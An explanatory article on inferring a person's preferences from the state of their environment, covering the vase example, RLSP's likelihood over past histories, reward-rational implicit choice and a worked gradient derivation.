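# Inferring an agent's goals from the states it leaves behind

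## What a state can show about the agent that shaped it

People and machines that pursue goals change their surroundings, and many of the changes last. An observer who arrives later can therefore sometimes infer what an earlier agent wanted from the state of the place, without having watched the agent or asked it anything. Machine learning researchers took up this inference in 2019 as a way for robots to learn human preferences that nobody had written down. It belongs to a larger family of methods that infer goals from behaviour, but in the basic case the observer has only a single snapshot.

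*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Alice has been going about her business in a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She then switches on a household robot and sends it to a purple door. The shortest path runs through the vase, which Alice forgot to mention. The robot can predict that its plan will break the vase, but it has no grounds for counting that as bad.

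A vase that is still standing is evidence that Alice wants it intact. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) argue in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that if Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it by now. If she hadn't cared either way, she would probably have walked into it, so she must have wanted it intact. They call this the only consistent explanation, which is a little strong, since the second step is only probable. A vase in a locked cabinet could survive for decades even if Alice didn't care about it. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable an intact vase is under each hypothesis about Alice, which depends on how often she had the chance to break it.

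The room also has a carpet, but the robot learns almost nothing from it about Alice's preferences, because the room looks the same whether she loves walking on carpets or avoids them when she can.

Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give a more everyday example. You walk into a room, find an elaborate house of cards, and slow down at once, though nobody has told you not to topple it. They argue that you can tell someone cares about it from the effort it took, since the cards did not stack themselves and nobody takes that much trouble over something they don't care about. They rule out past experience as an explanation because you have presumably never met this situation before, and evolution because hunter-gatherers did not come across card houses while foraging. They add that even a visitor who would enjoy knocking the house down knows that this would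 count as destruction.

I

t would be hasty, though, to leave experience out altogether. The visitor may never have seen a card house but has handled cards, and knows that they fall over unless someone places them with care. Without that knowledge a card house would be just another shape in the room.

The intact vase is evidence of restraint, since keeping it unbroken in a busy room takes Alice some trouble, and the card house is evidence of work. Evidence of work can also suggest tasks for a robot. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a basket of apples sits beside an apple tree. Someone had to put the apples in the basket, so Alice probably wants apples picked. Dust on the vase isn't evidence that she likes dust, because it would settle there whatever she wanted.

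### The vocabulary, in the vase room

To automate this reasoning, researchers describe the room as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.

A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, giving where Alice stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something she can do in one step, such as moving one square or staying put. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In the vase room, stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase, and no action mends it. An intact vase therefore rules out every history in which Alice stepped on it, however long ago, whereas footsteps on the carpet leave no lasting mark.

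A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. Alice begins in a *start state*, s_-T, acts for T steps (the *horizon*), and ends in the *observed state*, s_0, which is all the robot sees. A *past trajectory* is any trajectory that ends in s_0. Shah and colleagues call s_0 the initial state because the robot's history begins where Alice's ends. The robot often does not know the start state, and it has to assume a horizon. This assumption affects what it can infer, because a vase that has survived a thousand steps of traffic is better evidence of care than one that has survived three.

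A *reward function* gives each state a numerical score, which stands for what an agent is trying to achieve. It works on *features*, the measured properties of a state. For the vase room, Shah and colleagues use the number of broken vases, whether the agent is standing on carpet, and whether it is at each of the doors. The reward is linear in these features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The robot's *specified reward*, the one its designer wrote down, puts a positive weight on the purple door and zero on everything else. Breaking the vase is then a *side effect*, a change to which the specified reward gives zero weight. Alice puts a negative weight on broken vases. Inferring her goals means finding her weights, which define the *inferred reward*. The robot can discover that she minds broken vases only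 if one of its features tracks them.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each state. The obvious assumption would be that Alice always takes the best action, but it makes a brittle model of a person. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the optimal policy in such a problem generally picks one single action in each state. An observer who took Alice for a perfect optimiser would have to throw out a correct hypothesis about her goals after one clumsy step. The usual remedy is to treat her as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

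π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

The left side is the probability that she takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is, roughly, the total reward she can expect over her remaining steps if she takes that action now. (In the version that Shah and colleagues use, Q also includes a bonus for randomness in her later choices.)

In this model, the fewer points a mistake loses Alice, the more likely she is to make it. Suppose she has two routes to the door that differ only in that one goes through the vase. Her weight on broken vases is −0.5, and the vase would stay broken in all six remaining states, so breaking it would lose her 3 points. The odds that she goes round it are therefore e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. If the weight were −0.01, she would lose only 0.06 points, and the odds would be about 1.06 to 1, nearly a coin toss.

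The randomness can be interpreted in different ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who use much the same formula assume people choose their best option given things the observer cannot see, whereas an early Bayesian method in machine learning treated the randomness as error. If Alice once brushed past the vase, she may have been careless or avoiding a wet patch on the floor.

### From recorded behaviour to a single state

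*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward from behaviour, normally recorded trajectories, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which is in Google Maps, researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The inference is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Two rewards can also produce identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the dynamics change. Each method therefore needs a way to choose among the candidates. Maximum-entropy methods select the policy that adds the fewest assumptions beyond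 what the data require. Each method also needs a model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal humans assumed that their policy stays fixed, which leaves out anyone who is still learning.

The difficulty of the inference depends on what data the observer has. With full trajectories, the robot would see Alice approach the vase and take extra steps to get around it, perhaps dozens of times. Each detour takes effort, which is direct evidence that she cares about the vase. Such recordings exist when, for example, a person guides a robot's arm by hand and the robot logs its joint angles (the states) and joint torques (the actions).

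Often an agent's actions aren't recorded. For example, a video of someone handling an object doesn't show the torques they applied. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that learn from sequences of states alone. In the vase room, the missing actions would matter little, because two successive positions are normally enough to work out which way Alice stepped. Learning from states is also more flexible. A slow robot cannot copy the exact actions of a fast one, but it may still be able to learn from the states the fast one passed through.

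With a single state, the robot loses nearly all of this information. It cannot see the detours or tell whether Alice passed the vase twice or two hundred times. Shah and colleagues call this problem inverse reinforcement learning from a single state. The robot has to use its knowledge of the dynamics to work out which histories could have led to the state it observes. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this by summing over all possible past trajectories.

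Knowing the dynamics also lets a robot separate what Alice did from everything else that happened in the room. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the card-house article, distinguishes what the user could not control from what she deliberately designed. A robot that did not know that dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice had put the dust on her vase on purpose.

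The observed state, s_0, differs from a *goal state*, though both are single states that an agent receives as guidance. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes it, the goal is typically a particular state, and the agent earns reward only for reaching it. A designer chooses that state deliberately, whereas s_0 is how the room happened to be when the robot started up, including the dust and anything Alice had not got round to, along with the vase. A robot that took s_0 as its goal would also have nothing to do, because it starts there. The observed state is useful only as evidence, and the robot still has to work out which parts of it Alice cared about.

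### Where the idea came from

Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan did the 2019 work at the University of California, Berkeley. Shah later wrote a doctoral dissertation on the idea. In *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises the argument that, because people have optimised their environment to suit their preferences, an AI system should be able to infer some of those preferences by observing it.

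Shah and Krasheninnikov were motivated by a practical problem, which is that someone designing a reward function can easily forget to rule out behavior that no designer wants. Their example is a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, with later points worth less so that it has a reason to hurry. It might track dirt and oil across the furniture, because cleaning up takes time and earns nothing, or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles on its way to the table. If the electricity failed, it would keep trying to serve. People are so used to clean furniture and upright bottles that they don't think to specify these preferences, and there are a great many of them.

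Shah and colleagues connect this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence of describing in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone, such as the colour of an object that someone moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version as more or less solved, but the designer of a reward function still has a similar problem, because a reward that describes only the task leaves out everything that should stay the same.

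One informal remedy is to have the robot change as little as possible. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that this also discourages changes people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, because making coffee affects the water and the coffee machine. Still, their own idea explains why the remedy is tempting. If people have already arranged a room to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse, so doing nothing will often be one of the better options.

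By 2021 there was a second motive, which was to reduce the effort of giving human feedback. Lindner and Shah cite an earlier method that learns a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of video clips. It needed 750 comparisons to train the Cheetah, a simulated robot, to run forward. An observed state takes no extra effort from the person, because she has already shaped it by living in the environment.

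## How possible histories turn a state into evidence

To learn from the room, the robot has to compare guesses about what Alice wants. For each candidate reward, it works out how probable this room would be if Alice had been pursuing that reward. A reward that would have made the room likely becomes more probable relative to one that would have made it unlikely.

### Scoring a reward by its histories

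The robot never saw what Alice did, so it has to allow for everything she might have done. Shah and colleagues start from the probability of a single trajectory τ, given that Alice's reward has weights θ:

p(τ | θ) = p(s_-T) · ∏ π(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

Here p(s_-T) is the probability that Alice began in that start state. The product runs over her steps, and each step contributes two factors, π from her policy and P from the dynamics. The probability of the observed state is then the sum over all past trajectories:

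p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s_0

This sum is the *likelihood* of the observed state. An ordinary history that ends in s_0 adds much more to it than a roundabout one that few people would follow. If the vase is intact in s_0, histories in which Alice stepped on it add nothing.

Alice's weights appear only in the policy factors, because the start state and the dynamics don't depend on what she wants. Two candidate rewards therefore get different scores only if they would have led her to act differently in a way that would show in s_0.

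The likelihood is easier to picture as the result of a simulation. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe an idealised algorithm, far too slow to run, that simulates what Alice would do under every possible reward and keeps the rewards whose outcomes are compatible with the room. This test is crude because an Alice who doesn't care about the vase could still avoid it by luck. The likelihood is the fraction of simulated Alices with a given reward who end up in exactly s_0, so it is higher for rewards that lead there more often.

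Bayes' rule turns these scores into beliefs:

p(θ | s_0) ∝ p(s_0 | θ) · p(θ)

The *prior*, p(θ), is how plausible the robot found each reward before it looked at the room, and the *posterior*, p(θ | s_0), is how plausible it should find each one afterwards. With only two candidate rewards, the robot multiplies its prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods to get its posterior odds.

### Restraint and work: two illustrations

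The numbers in both illustrations are invented. The illustrations also assume how often each kind of Alice acts, whereas the full method derives this from her reward.

An intact vase can be evidence of restraint. Suppose an indifferent Alice breaks the vase with probability 0.1 on each step, a careful Alice never breaks it, and it is still intact after 20 steps. Every possible history of a careful Alice leaves the vase intact, so the likelihood of this state is 1 if she is careful. An indifferent Alice must have missed the vase 20 times in a row, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. A robot that began with even odds should now assign probability 1/(1 + 0.12), or 0.89, to Alice being careful. After only one step, that probability would have been 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53.

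The robot's conclusion after 20 steps depends on its prior and on how likely an indifferent Alice is to break the vase. A robot that started with a probability of 0.1 that Alice cares about the vase would reach only 0.48. If the vase stood so far out of the way that an indifferent Alice would break it with probability 0.001 per step, 20 steps would raise a prior of 0.5 only to 0.505.

A Boltzmann-rational Alice always has some chance of a slip, even when she is careful. If the careful Alice breaks the vase with probability 0.005 per step, the probability that Alice is careful, given an intact vase, drops only from 0.89 to 0.88. Over a thousand steps, even the careful Alice would almost certainly break the vase, but the indifferent Alice's chance of leaving it intact falls much faster, so an intact vase becomes stronger evidence of care as the number of steps grows.

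Suppose Alice picks an apple with probability 0.2 on each step if she is eager and 0.02 if she is indifferent. The apple basket started empty and now holds two apples. If Alice has had 10 steps, there are 45 pairs of steps on which she could have picked them. The likelihood of finding two apples is the sum of the probabilities of these 45 histories, which is 0.30 if she is eager and 0.015 if she is indifferent. Two apples are therefore evidence of eagerness, with a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

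If Alice has had 100 steps, the same two apples suggest instead that she is indifferent. An eager Alice would have picked about 20 by now, and her chance of having picked only two is about 6 in 100 million. An indifferent Alice's chance is 0.27, so picking only two is about 4 million times more likely if she is indifferent.

| Steps Alice has had | Intact vase: odds on care | Two apples: odds on eagerness |
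|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 20 | 8.2 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 194 to 1 | 1 to 170 |
| 100 | 38,000 to 1 | 1 to 4.3 million |

Evidence of restraint grows with time, because each step was another chance to break the vase. Evidence of a task depends on how much Alice could have done in the time she had. With these numbers, two apples are evidence of eagerness only if she had fewer than about 25 steps. The robot's assumed horizon affects the two kinds of evidence differently, as Shah and colleagues found when they tested their algorithm with incorrect horizons.

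The 4 million figure is less impressive than it looks because it compares only two kinds of Alice. A mildly keen Alice, who picks an apple with probability 0.05 per step, would be only about 3 to 1 behind the indifferent one after 100 steps. So the robot has learned only that Alice isn't very keen, and even that assumes there were more apples to pick. If the tree bore only two, an eager Alice would have picked both and stopped, and the full 100 steps would favour eagerness again, though by less than 2 to 1.

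The start state matters just as much. Suppose the robot doesn't know that the basket began empty, and thinks it equally likely to have held none, one or two apples. The sum now includes histories in which Alice picked nothing, which is what one would expect if she were indifferent. After 10 steps, the evidence shifts from 20 to 1 for eagerness to about 3 to 2 for indifference. Knowing the start state matters less for the vase, because a vase that is whole now must have been whole at the start.

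### When a feature is informative

A feature is informative only if its condition would have been different under different rewards. If changing one of Alice's weights does not change p(s_0 | θ), the robot learns nothing about that weight from the observed state and keeps its prior. The robot can therefore learn about Alice's weight on the vase from the state of her room, but not about her weight on the carpet.

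The carpet can still provide a little evidence, because the observed state includes Alice's position. If she is standing on the carpet when the robot starts up, that is slight evidence that she likes it there.

Other carpets can be highly informative. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe two routes to a goal, one across a carpet and the other along a paved path. They argue that if the carpet is pristine, people must have kept off it on purpose, and the robot should too. This carpet differs from Alice's in its dynamics, because walking on it leaves marks. The inference also requires that people had a reason to walk on the carpet. If the paved path were much shorter, they would have taken it anyway, and a clean carpet would be weak evidence that they meant to avoid walking on it.

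Shah and Krasheninnikov offer effort as a rule of thumb. Anything that takes Alice effort will not happen under the vast majority of rewards, so finding it narrows down what her reward could be, whereas anything that takes no effort happens under most rewards and doesn't help. This is a good rule, but the likelihood also depends on effort that Alice could have made and didn't. Dust on the vase doesn't show that Alice likes dust, but it is some evidence that she doesn't much mind it, because if she hated dust, she would have wiped it off, given the time.

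Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the mess how clean he would ideally like the room to be, since someone who doesn't care about tidiness could leave the same mess as someone who cares but has a deadline.

A state can also be evidence about a combination of features without showing which of them the agent cares about. Every apple in the basket came off a tree, so the robot may be confident that Alice likes moving apples from trees to baskets but unable to tell whether she wants full baskets or bare trees. The difference would matter if the robot could later knock the apples to the ground.

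### The reward that fits too well

If the robot may consider any reward at all, one of them will beat every sensible candidate. It pays 1 for being in exactly the observed state and 0 for being anywhere else:

r(s) = 1 if s = s_0, and 0 otherwise

If we multiply this reward by a large enough constant, an Alice with the scaled reward would go straight to s_0 and try to be there at the end. In a simple room where she can reach s_0 reliably, the likelihood of s_0 under the scaled reward is close to 1.

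The hypothesis that Alice is careful with vases gives s_0 a lower likelihood. It predicts an intact vase, but s_0 also records which square Alice is standing on. If a careful Alice could equally well have been on any of 20 squares, the likelihood of the exact state is 1/20, so the state is 20 times as likely under the absurd reward. The absurd reward fits better because it accounts for the room's incidental details as well as everything Alice cared about.

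Researchers call such a reward *degenerate*. It would be as useless to the robot as making s_0 its goal, because the robot is already in that state. If anything changed, the reward would be 0 whether the robot had smashed the vase or nudged a chair.

A similar problem arises when inferring goals from recorded behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that an observer who knows the single best action in each state can always propose a reward that is positive for that action and zero for all others. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it. The formal limits on identifying rewards go further, but this is already a practical problem, and it is worse when the observer has one state instead of many recordings.

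Features are the main defence against inferring a reward function that singles out the observed state, s_0. When the reward is linear in a short list of features, any two states with the same feature values must get the same reward. With features for broken vases, carpet and doors, any reward function the robot infers must give s_0 the same reward as every other state in which the vase is whole and Alice is on bare floor away from the doors.

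Lindner and Shah considered dropping this restriction and letting a neural network learn both the features and the reward. They concluded that this would not work, because a single state contains too little information to show which features matter, and the network would probably just learn to recognise s_0. They kept the linear reward and used other data to learn the features separately.

A prior can also exclude rewards that single out one exact state, if it gives them very little probability. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which favours weights close to zero and so keeps them from growing without limit. But if each state had its own weight, a moderate weight on s_0 would be as plausible under this prior as the same weight on any other state. Their method relies mostly on hand-picked features to exclude such rewards, so some of what the robot appears to learn about Alice comes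 from the designer's choice of features.

Histories can be degenerate too. If the robot knows nothing about the start state, s_-T, it can suppose that Alice began in s_0 and never did anything. Lindner and Shah warn that their method could infer this history, though it did not in their experiments. Knowing something about s_-T, even just that the basket was once empty, rules this history out.

### The state as a choice

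The 2019 method treats the room as the outcome of many small decisions. Jeon and colleagues propose treating it as one decision, so that a robot can handle it in the same way as other evidence about what people want. Their framework, *reward-rational implicit choice*, treats many kinds of human behaviour as roughly good choices from a set of options, even though people often don't think of themselves as choosing.

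The framework needs two ingredients. The *choice set*, C, contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding function*, ψ, translates each option into a trajectory, or a spread of possible trajectories, because a reward can score trajectories but cannot score a word or the press of a button. The person is then Boltzmann-rational over the options:

P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option she picks and r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the trajectory it stands for, or the average reward if it stands for several. The number β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

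An off switch shows why both ingredients are needed. When Alice presses it, her choice set consists of pressing and not pressing. Pressing stands for the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is, while not pressing stands for the one in which it continues as planned. Her press is therefore evidence that she prefers the first trajectory, and the robot can learn from it what to avoid next time.

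When the state of the world is treated as Alice's choice, the choice set contains the states she could have left behind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, limit it to states she could reach in T steps. The grounding function maps each state to the trajectories that end there, all weighted equally. Alice "chooses" the intact vase over the broken one if the trajectories that leave it intact have a higher average reward than those that leave it broken.

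Jeon and colleagues describe the resulting formula as almost the same as the 2019 one. Their formula averages the histories' rewards inside the exponential, whereas Shah and colleagues add up the histories' probabilities. The two would agree only if a linear rule replaced the Boltzmann one, and the choice between them makes a large difference in the vase illustration.

Suppose the choice set has just two states, vase intact and vase broken. An indifferent Alice gets the same reward from every history, so the choice model gives each state a probability of one half, however much has happened in the room. A careful Alice can raise the probability of the intact vase to at most 1, so the evidence for care can never exceed 2 to 1. Under the 2019 sum, the ratio had passed 8 to 1 after 20 steps and was still growing.

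The choice model misses this evidence because it doesn't account for accidents. If Alice were indifferent to the vase, she would probably have broken it by accident, which is the main reason an intact vase is informative. Alice chose her steps, and the state of the room resulted from them, so the sum over histories seems the better model for a single observed state.

The framework helps in combining evidence. Jeon and colleagues show that if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed, the robot can multiply their likelihoods. If the state of the room favours care by 8 to 1, and Alice's lunge for the off switch as the robot nears the vase favours it by 5 to 1, together they favour it by 40 to 1. This step doesn't require the choice model of the state, and the robot could use the 2019 likelihood just as well.

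Researchers still use the framework, mainly for feedback that people give on purpose. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, but not to the state of the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

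The framework also makes explicit what the robot thinks Alice could have done, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Freedman and colleagues show how this assumption can mislead the robot, using the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. The same shop sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

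They then simulated such mistakes in four small gridworlds, using demonstrations as the evidence. Most of the time a wrong choice set did little harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. Severe losses arose when the best option existed only in the robot's version of the choice set and the human's version also contained options that the robot's lacked. At worst, what the human did was the worst option in the robot's version, judged by her true reward, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

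The same mistake is easy to make with an observed state, though Freedman and colleagues did not test this case. Suppose Alice has no ladder, so she picks the only two apples she can reach. A robot that believes she could have filled the basket will count a full basket as an option she turned down and conclude that she doesn't like apples.

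## Computing the reward exactly from one state

The robot can use Bayes' rule to score any reward, but it cannot try them all because each weight in θ can take any value. RLSP instead starts with a guess at Alice's weights, computes how the probability of the observed state s_0 would change if each weight went up slightly, and shifts the weights to make s_0 more probable. It repeats this until the weights settle. This is gradient ascent on ln p(s_0 | θ). The *gradient*, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Taking the logarithm turns long products into sums without changing which weights make s_0 most probable.

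### The model of Alice

For every guess at θ, the robot needs to know how Alice would behave. Shah and colleagues take her policy from *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed for recorded trajectories. It rests on a pair of formulas known as the soft Bellman equations:

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ P(s' | s, a) · V_t+1(s'), summing over next states s'

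V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a)), summing over actions a

The policy follows from them:

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q_t(s, a) adds the reward of the current state to the average value of the states the action may lead to. V_t(s) is the value of being in s before Alice has chosen an action. It is a *soft maximum* of the Q values, a little higher than the largest Q, which would be the value for a perfect planner. If Alice has two actions worth 3 and 0, V is 3.05, and if both are worth 3, V is 3.69. The excess comes from the bonus for randomness, which is largest when several actions are equally good. The policy subtracts V so that the probabilities add up to 1.

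The robot solves these equations backwards in time. It sets V to zero after the observation, then computes Q and V for time 0, time −1, and so on back to −T. The modelled Alice therefore plans as if nothing after s_0 mattered to her. This is an odd assumption, because the real Alice still lives in the room.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive the policy in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many policies would produce the same average feature totals as a set of demonstrations. The method picks the one with the most *causal entropy*, a measure of how random the actions are, given what the agent knew when it chose each one. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match in feature totals.

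The word "causal" matters when the environment involves chance. In Gleave and Toyer's example, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. A simpler version of the method, without the causal condition, assumes the agent can choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough, this version predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though the safe path has the higher expected return. An observer who modelled Alice this way would mistake outcomes she reached by luck for outcomes she wanted.

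### The gradient when the history is known

Suppose the robot knew Alice's whole trajectory. Only the policy factors in the trajectory's probability depend on θ, and the logarithm of each is Q − V. To calculate how the log-probability changes with θ, the robot therefore needs the derivatives of Q and V with respect to θ.

These slopes have a simple meaning. If a weight goes up slightly, V goes up by that amount times the total of the corresponding feature that Alice can expect from now until the end. Let F_t(s) be the list of these expected totals, counting the current state. Then ∇V_t(s) = F_t(s), and the action Alice takes at time t contributes

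g(s_t, a_t) = f(s_t) + Σ P(s' | s_t, a_t) · F_t+1(s') − F_t(s_t)

The first two terms are the feature totals Alice could expect after choosing a_t, and the last is the totals she could expect before choosing. Suppose that walking around the vase cut the expected number of timesteps with a broken vase from 2 to 0.5. Then g is −1.5 for that feature, and lowering the feature's weight would make that action more probable. Her last action, a_0, contributes nothing because it has no consequences in the model, so all actions are equally good at that point.

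Adding up the contributions and rearranging them gives the gradient for one trajectory:

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ f(s_t) − F_-T(s_-T) + C

Σ f(s_t) sums the features along the trajectory, and F_-T(s_-T) is the total that the current guess at θ predicts from the start state. The weight on broken vases goes down if Alice passed fewer of them than predicted, and the weight on carpet goes up if she spent more time on it than predicted.

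C corrects for chance:

C = Σ ( Σ P(s' | s_t, a_t) · F_t+1(s') − F_t+1(s_t+1) )

For each step, C takes the feature totals Alice could expect before she knew how her action would turn out and subtracts the totals she could expect afterwards. If every action in the room has only one possible outcome, C is zero.

The robot needs C so that it doesn't attribute chance events to Alice's preferences. Suppose a draught has a 0.1 probability of breaking the vase in the next step, whatever Alice does, and the vase breaks. The trajectory contains one state with a broken vase, while the predicted number was 0.1. Without C, the gradient would be 0.9, and the robot would raise the weight on broken vases as though Alice had wanted one. C is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which cancels the gradient, so the robot learns nothing about Alice from the draught.

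The usual gradient for recorded trajectories leaves out C. This does little harm with many demonstrations, because good and bad luck even out, but Gleave and Toyer note that leaving it out is only an approximation when the data are finite. Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient because the approximation was not good enough for their purpose. Lindner and Shah later dropped C again in their approximate method, on the grounds that it is zero on average and takes a lot of computation. C is zero when averaged over everything that could have happened, but it need not average to zero given one particular observed state, as the broken vase shows.

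### Averaging over the histories

The robot doesn't know the trajectory, so it averages the gradient over all the past trajectories:

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | s_0, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s_0

The likelihood of s_0 is the sum of the probabilities of the past trajectories that end in s_0, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. The slope of a probability p is p times the slope of ln p. Dividing by p(s_0 | θ) then turns each trajectory's probability into its probability given the observed state, which is its weight in the average.

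Statisticians call this Fisher's identity. Del Moral, Doucet and Singh (2010), in *Forward Smoothing using Sequential Monte Carlo*, use it to fit models of processes that, like Alice's past, nobody can observe directly.

The weights in the average depend on the current guess at θ. If that guess implies that Alice dislikes carpet, histories in which she walked around it get more weight. Each time θ changes, the robot has to recompute her policy and reweigh the histories.

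The average would be exactly zero if it covered every trajectory the model could produce, so the robot learns only because the average is restricted to trajectories that end in s_0. When s_0 contains an intact vase and the current guess at the reward makes Alice likely to break vases, those trajectories contain fewer broken vases than the model predicts, so the weight on broken vases falls.

RLSP combines the possible histories at each step of the search, so it has only one set of weights to improve. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a more obvious approach, inferring a separate reward from every possible history and then combining the results, but this would be far too slow.

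Averaging over trajectories can make the likelihood harder to maximize. In a deterministic room with a known start state, the log-likelihood of a single trajectory has no false peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. A sum over trajectories can have several, because very different histories, with different motives, may end in the same state.

### How to avoid listing the histories

If Alice chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps, there are 5²⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 95 trillion. The robot can still compute the average exactly. The model's predictions depend only on the current state and the time, so the robot can merge histories that reach the same state at the same time. This is *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones.

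After solving for the policy, the robot makes another pass backwards in time to find the expected feature totals. It begins with F_0(s) = f(s), since only the final state is left to count at time 0, and uses

F_t(s) = f(s) + Σ π_t(a | s) · P(s' | s, a) · F_t+1(s'), summing over a and s'

It then works forwards from the start. The distribution over start states, p(s_-T), is an input, which can be a single known state or a spread over many. The probability of being in each later state is

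p(s_t+1) = Σ p(s_t) · π_t(a_t | s_t) · P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t), summing over s_t and a_t

Alongside these probabilities, the robot keeps a running total, G_t(s_t), for every state. To define it, take each partial history that reaches s_t at time t, multiply its probability by the sum of the g terms it has collected so far, and add up the results. G is zero at the start, and then

G_t+1(s_t+1) = Σ P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t) · π_t(a_t | s_t) · ( p(s_t) · g(s_t, a_t) + G_t(s_t) )

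again summing over s_t and a_t. Inside the brackets, G_t(s_t) is what the histories had already collected and p(s_t) · g(s_t, a_t) is what they pick up from the latest action. At the end, the robot looks up the entry for the state it actually observed and divides:

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = G_0(s_0) / p(s_0)

Del Moral and colleagues give a recursion of the same form, except that they divide by the probability at every step instead of once at the end. They say it is a special case of dynamic programming and that researchers have rediscovered it several times. Shah and colleagues' contribution with RLSP was to use this older recursion to infer a person's reward from one state.

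The method greatly reduces the computation needed for a small room. Suppose the room has 25 squares and one vase, which is either whole or broken, giving 50 states. With five actions and 20 steps, each pass covers 50 × 5 × 20 = 5,000 combinations of state, action and time.

But the robot has to list every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. A room with 30 vases has more than a billion combinations of whole and broken vases, even without counting Alice's position. The robot also has to know the dynamics, because P appears in each of these recursions, and Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that it can't learn them from a single state. Exact RLSP is therefore a method for gridworlds, and Lindner and Shah had to replace the sums with sampled histories to go beyond them.

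### One step by hand

The smallest useful case has one step and one feature, "broken", with weight θ. The vase is whole at time −1. Alice has two actions, breaking the vase or avoiding it, and the robot then finds it whole.

Breaking the vase earns Alice θ more than avoiding it, because the feature is 1 in the broken state and 0 in the intact one. The probability of an intact vase is therefore

p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^θ)

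If θ is 0, Alice doesn't care whether the vase breaks, and she avoids it with probability 0.5. The observed trajectory contains no broken vases, and the expected number under the model is 0.5, so the gradient is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The recursions give the same value. Avoiding the vase has g = −0.5 and probability 0.5, so G_0 is −0.25 for the intact state, and dividing by p(intact) = 0.5 gives −0.5.

So the robot keeps lowering θ. The gradient is always minus the probability that Alice would have broken the vase, which shrinks as θ falls but never reaches zero. At θ = −5 the model already gives an intact vase a probability of 0.993, and θ = −6 would fit slightly better. The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore diverges to minus infinity, and the robot would conclude from a single step that Alice would give up anything to save a vase.

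The Gaussian prior prevents this. With a standard one, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the robot adds the slope of the log prior, −θ, to the gradient. If the robot starts at 0 and changes θ by the full sum of the two slopes each time, it settles quickly:

| θ | Chance that Alice breaks the vase | Slope from the evidence | Slope from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
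| −0.500 | 0.378 | −0.378 | +0.500 | +0.122 |
| −0.378 | 0.407 | −0.407 | +0.378 | −0.029 |
| −0.407 | 0.400 | −0.400 | +0.407 | +0.007 |

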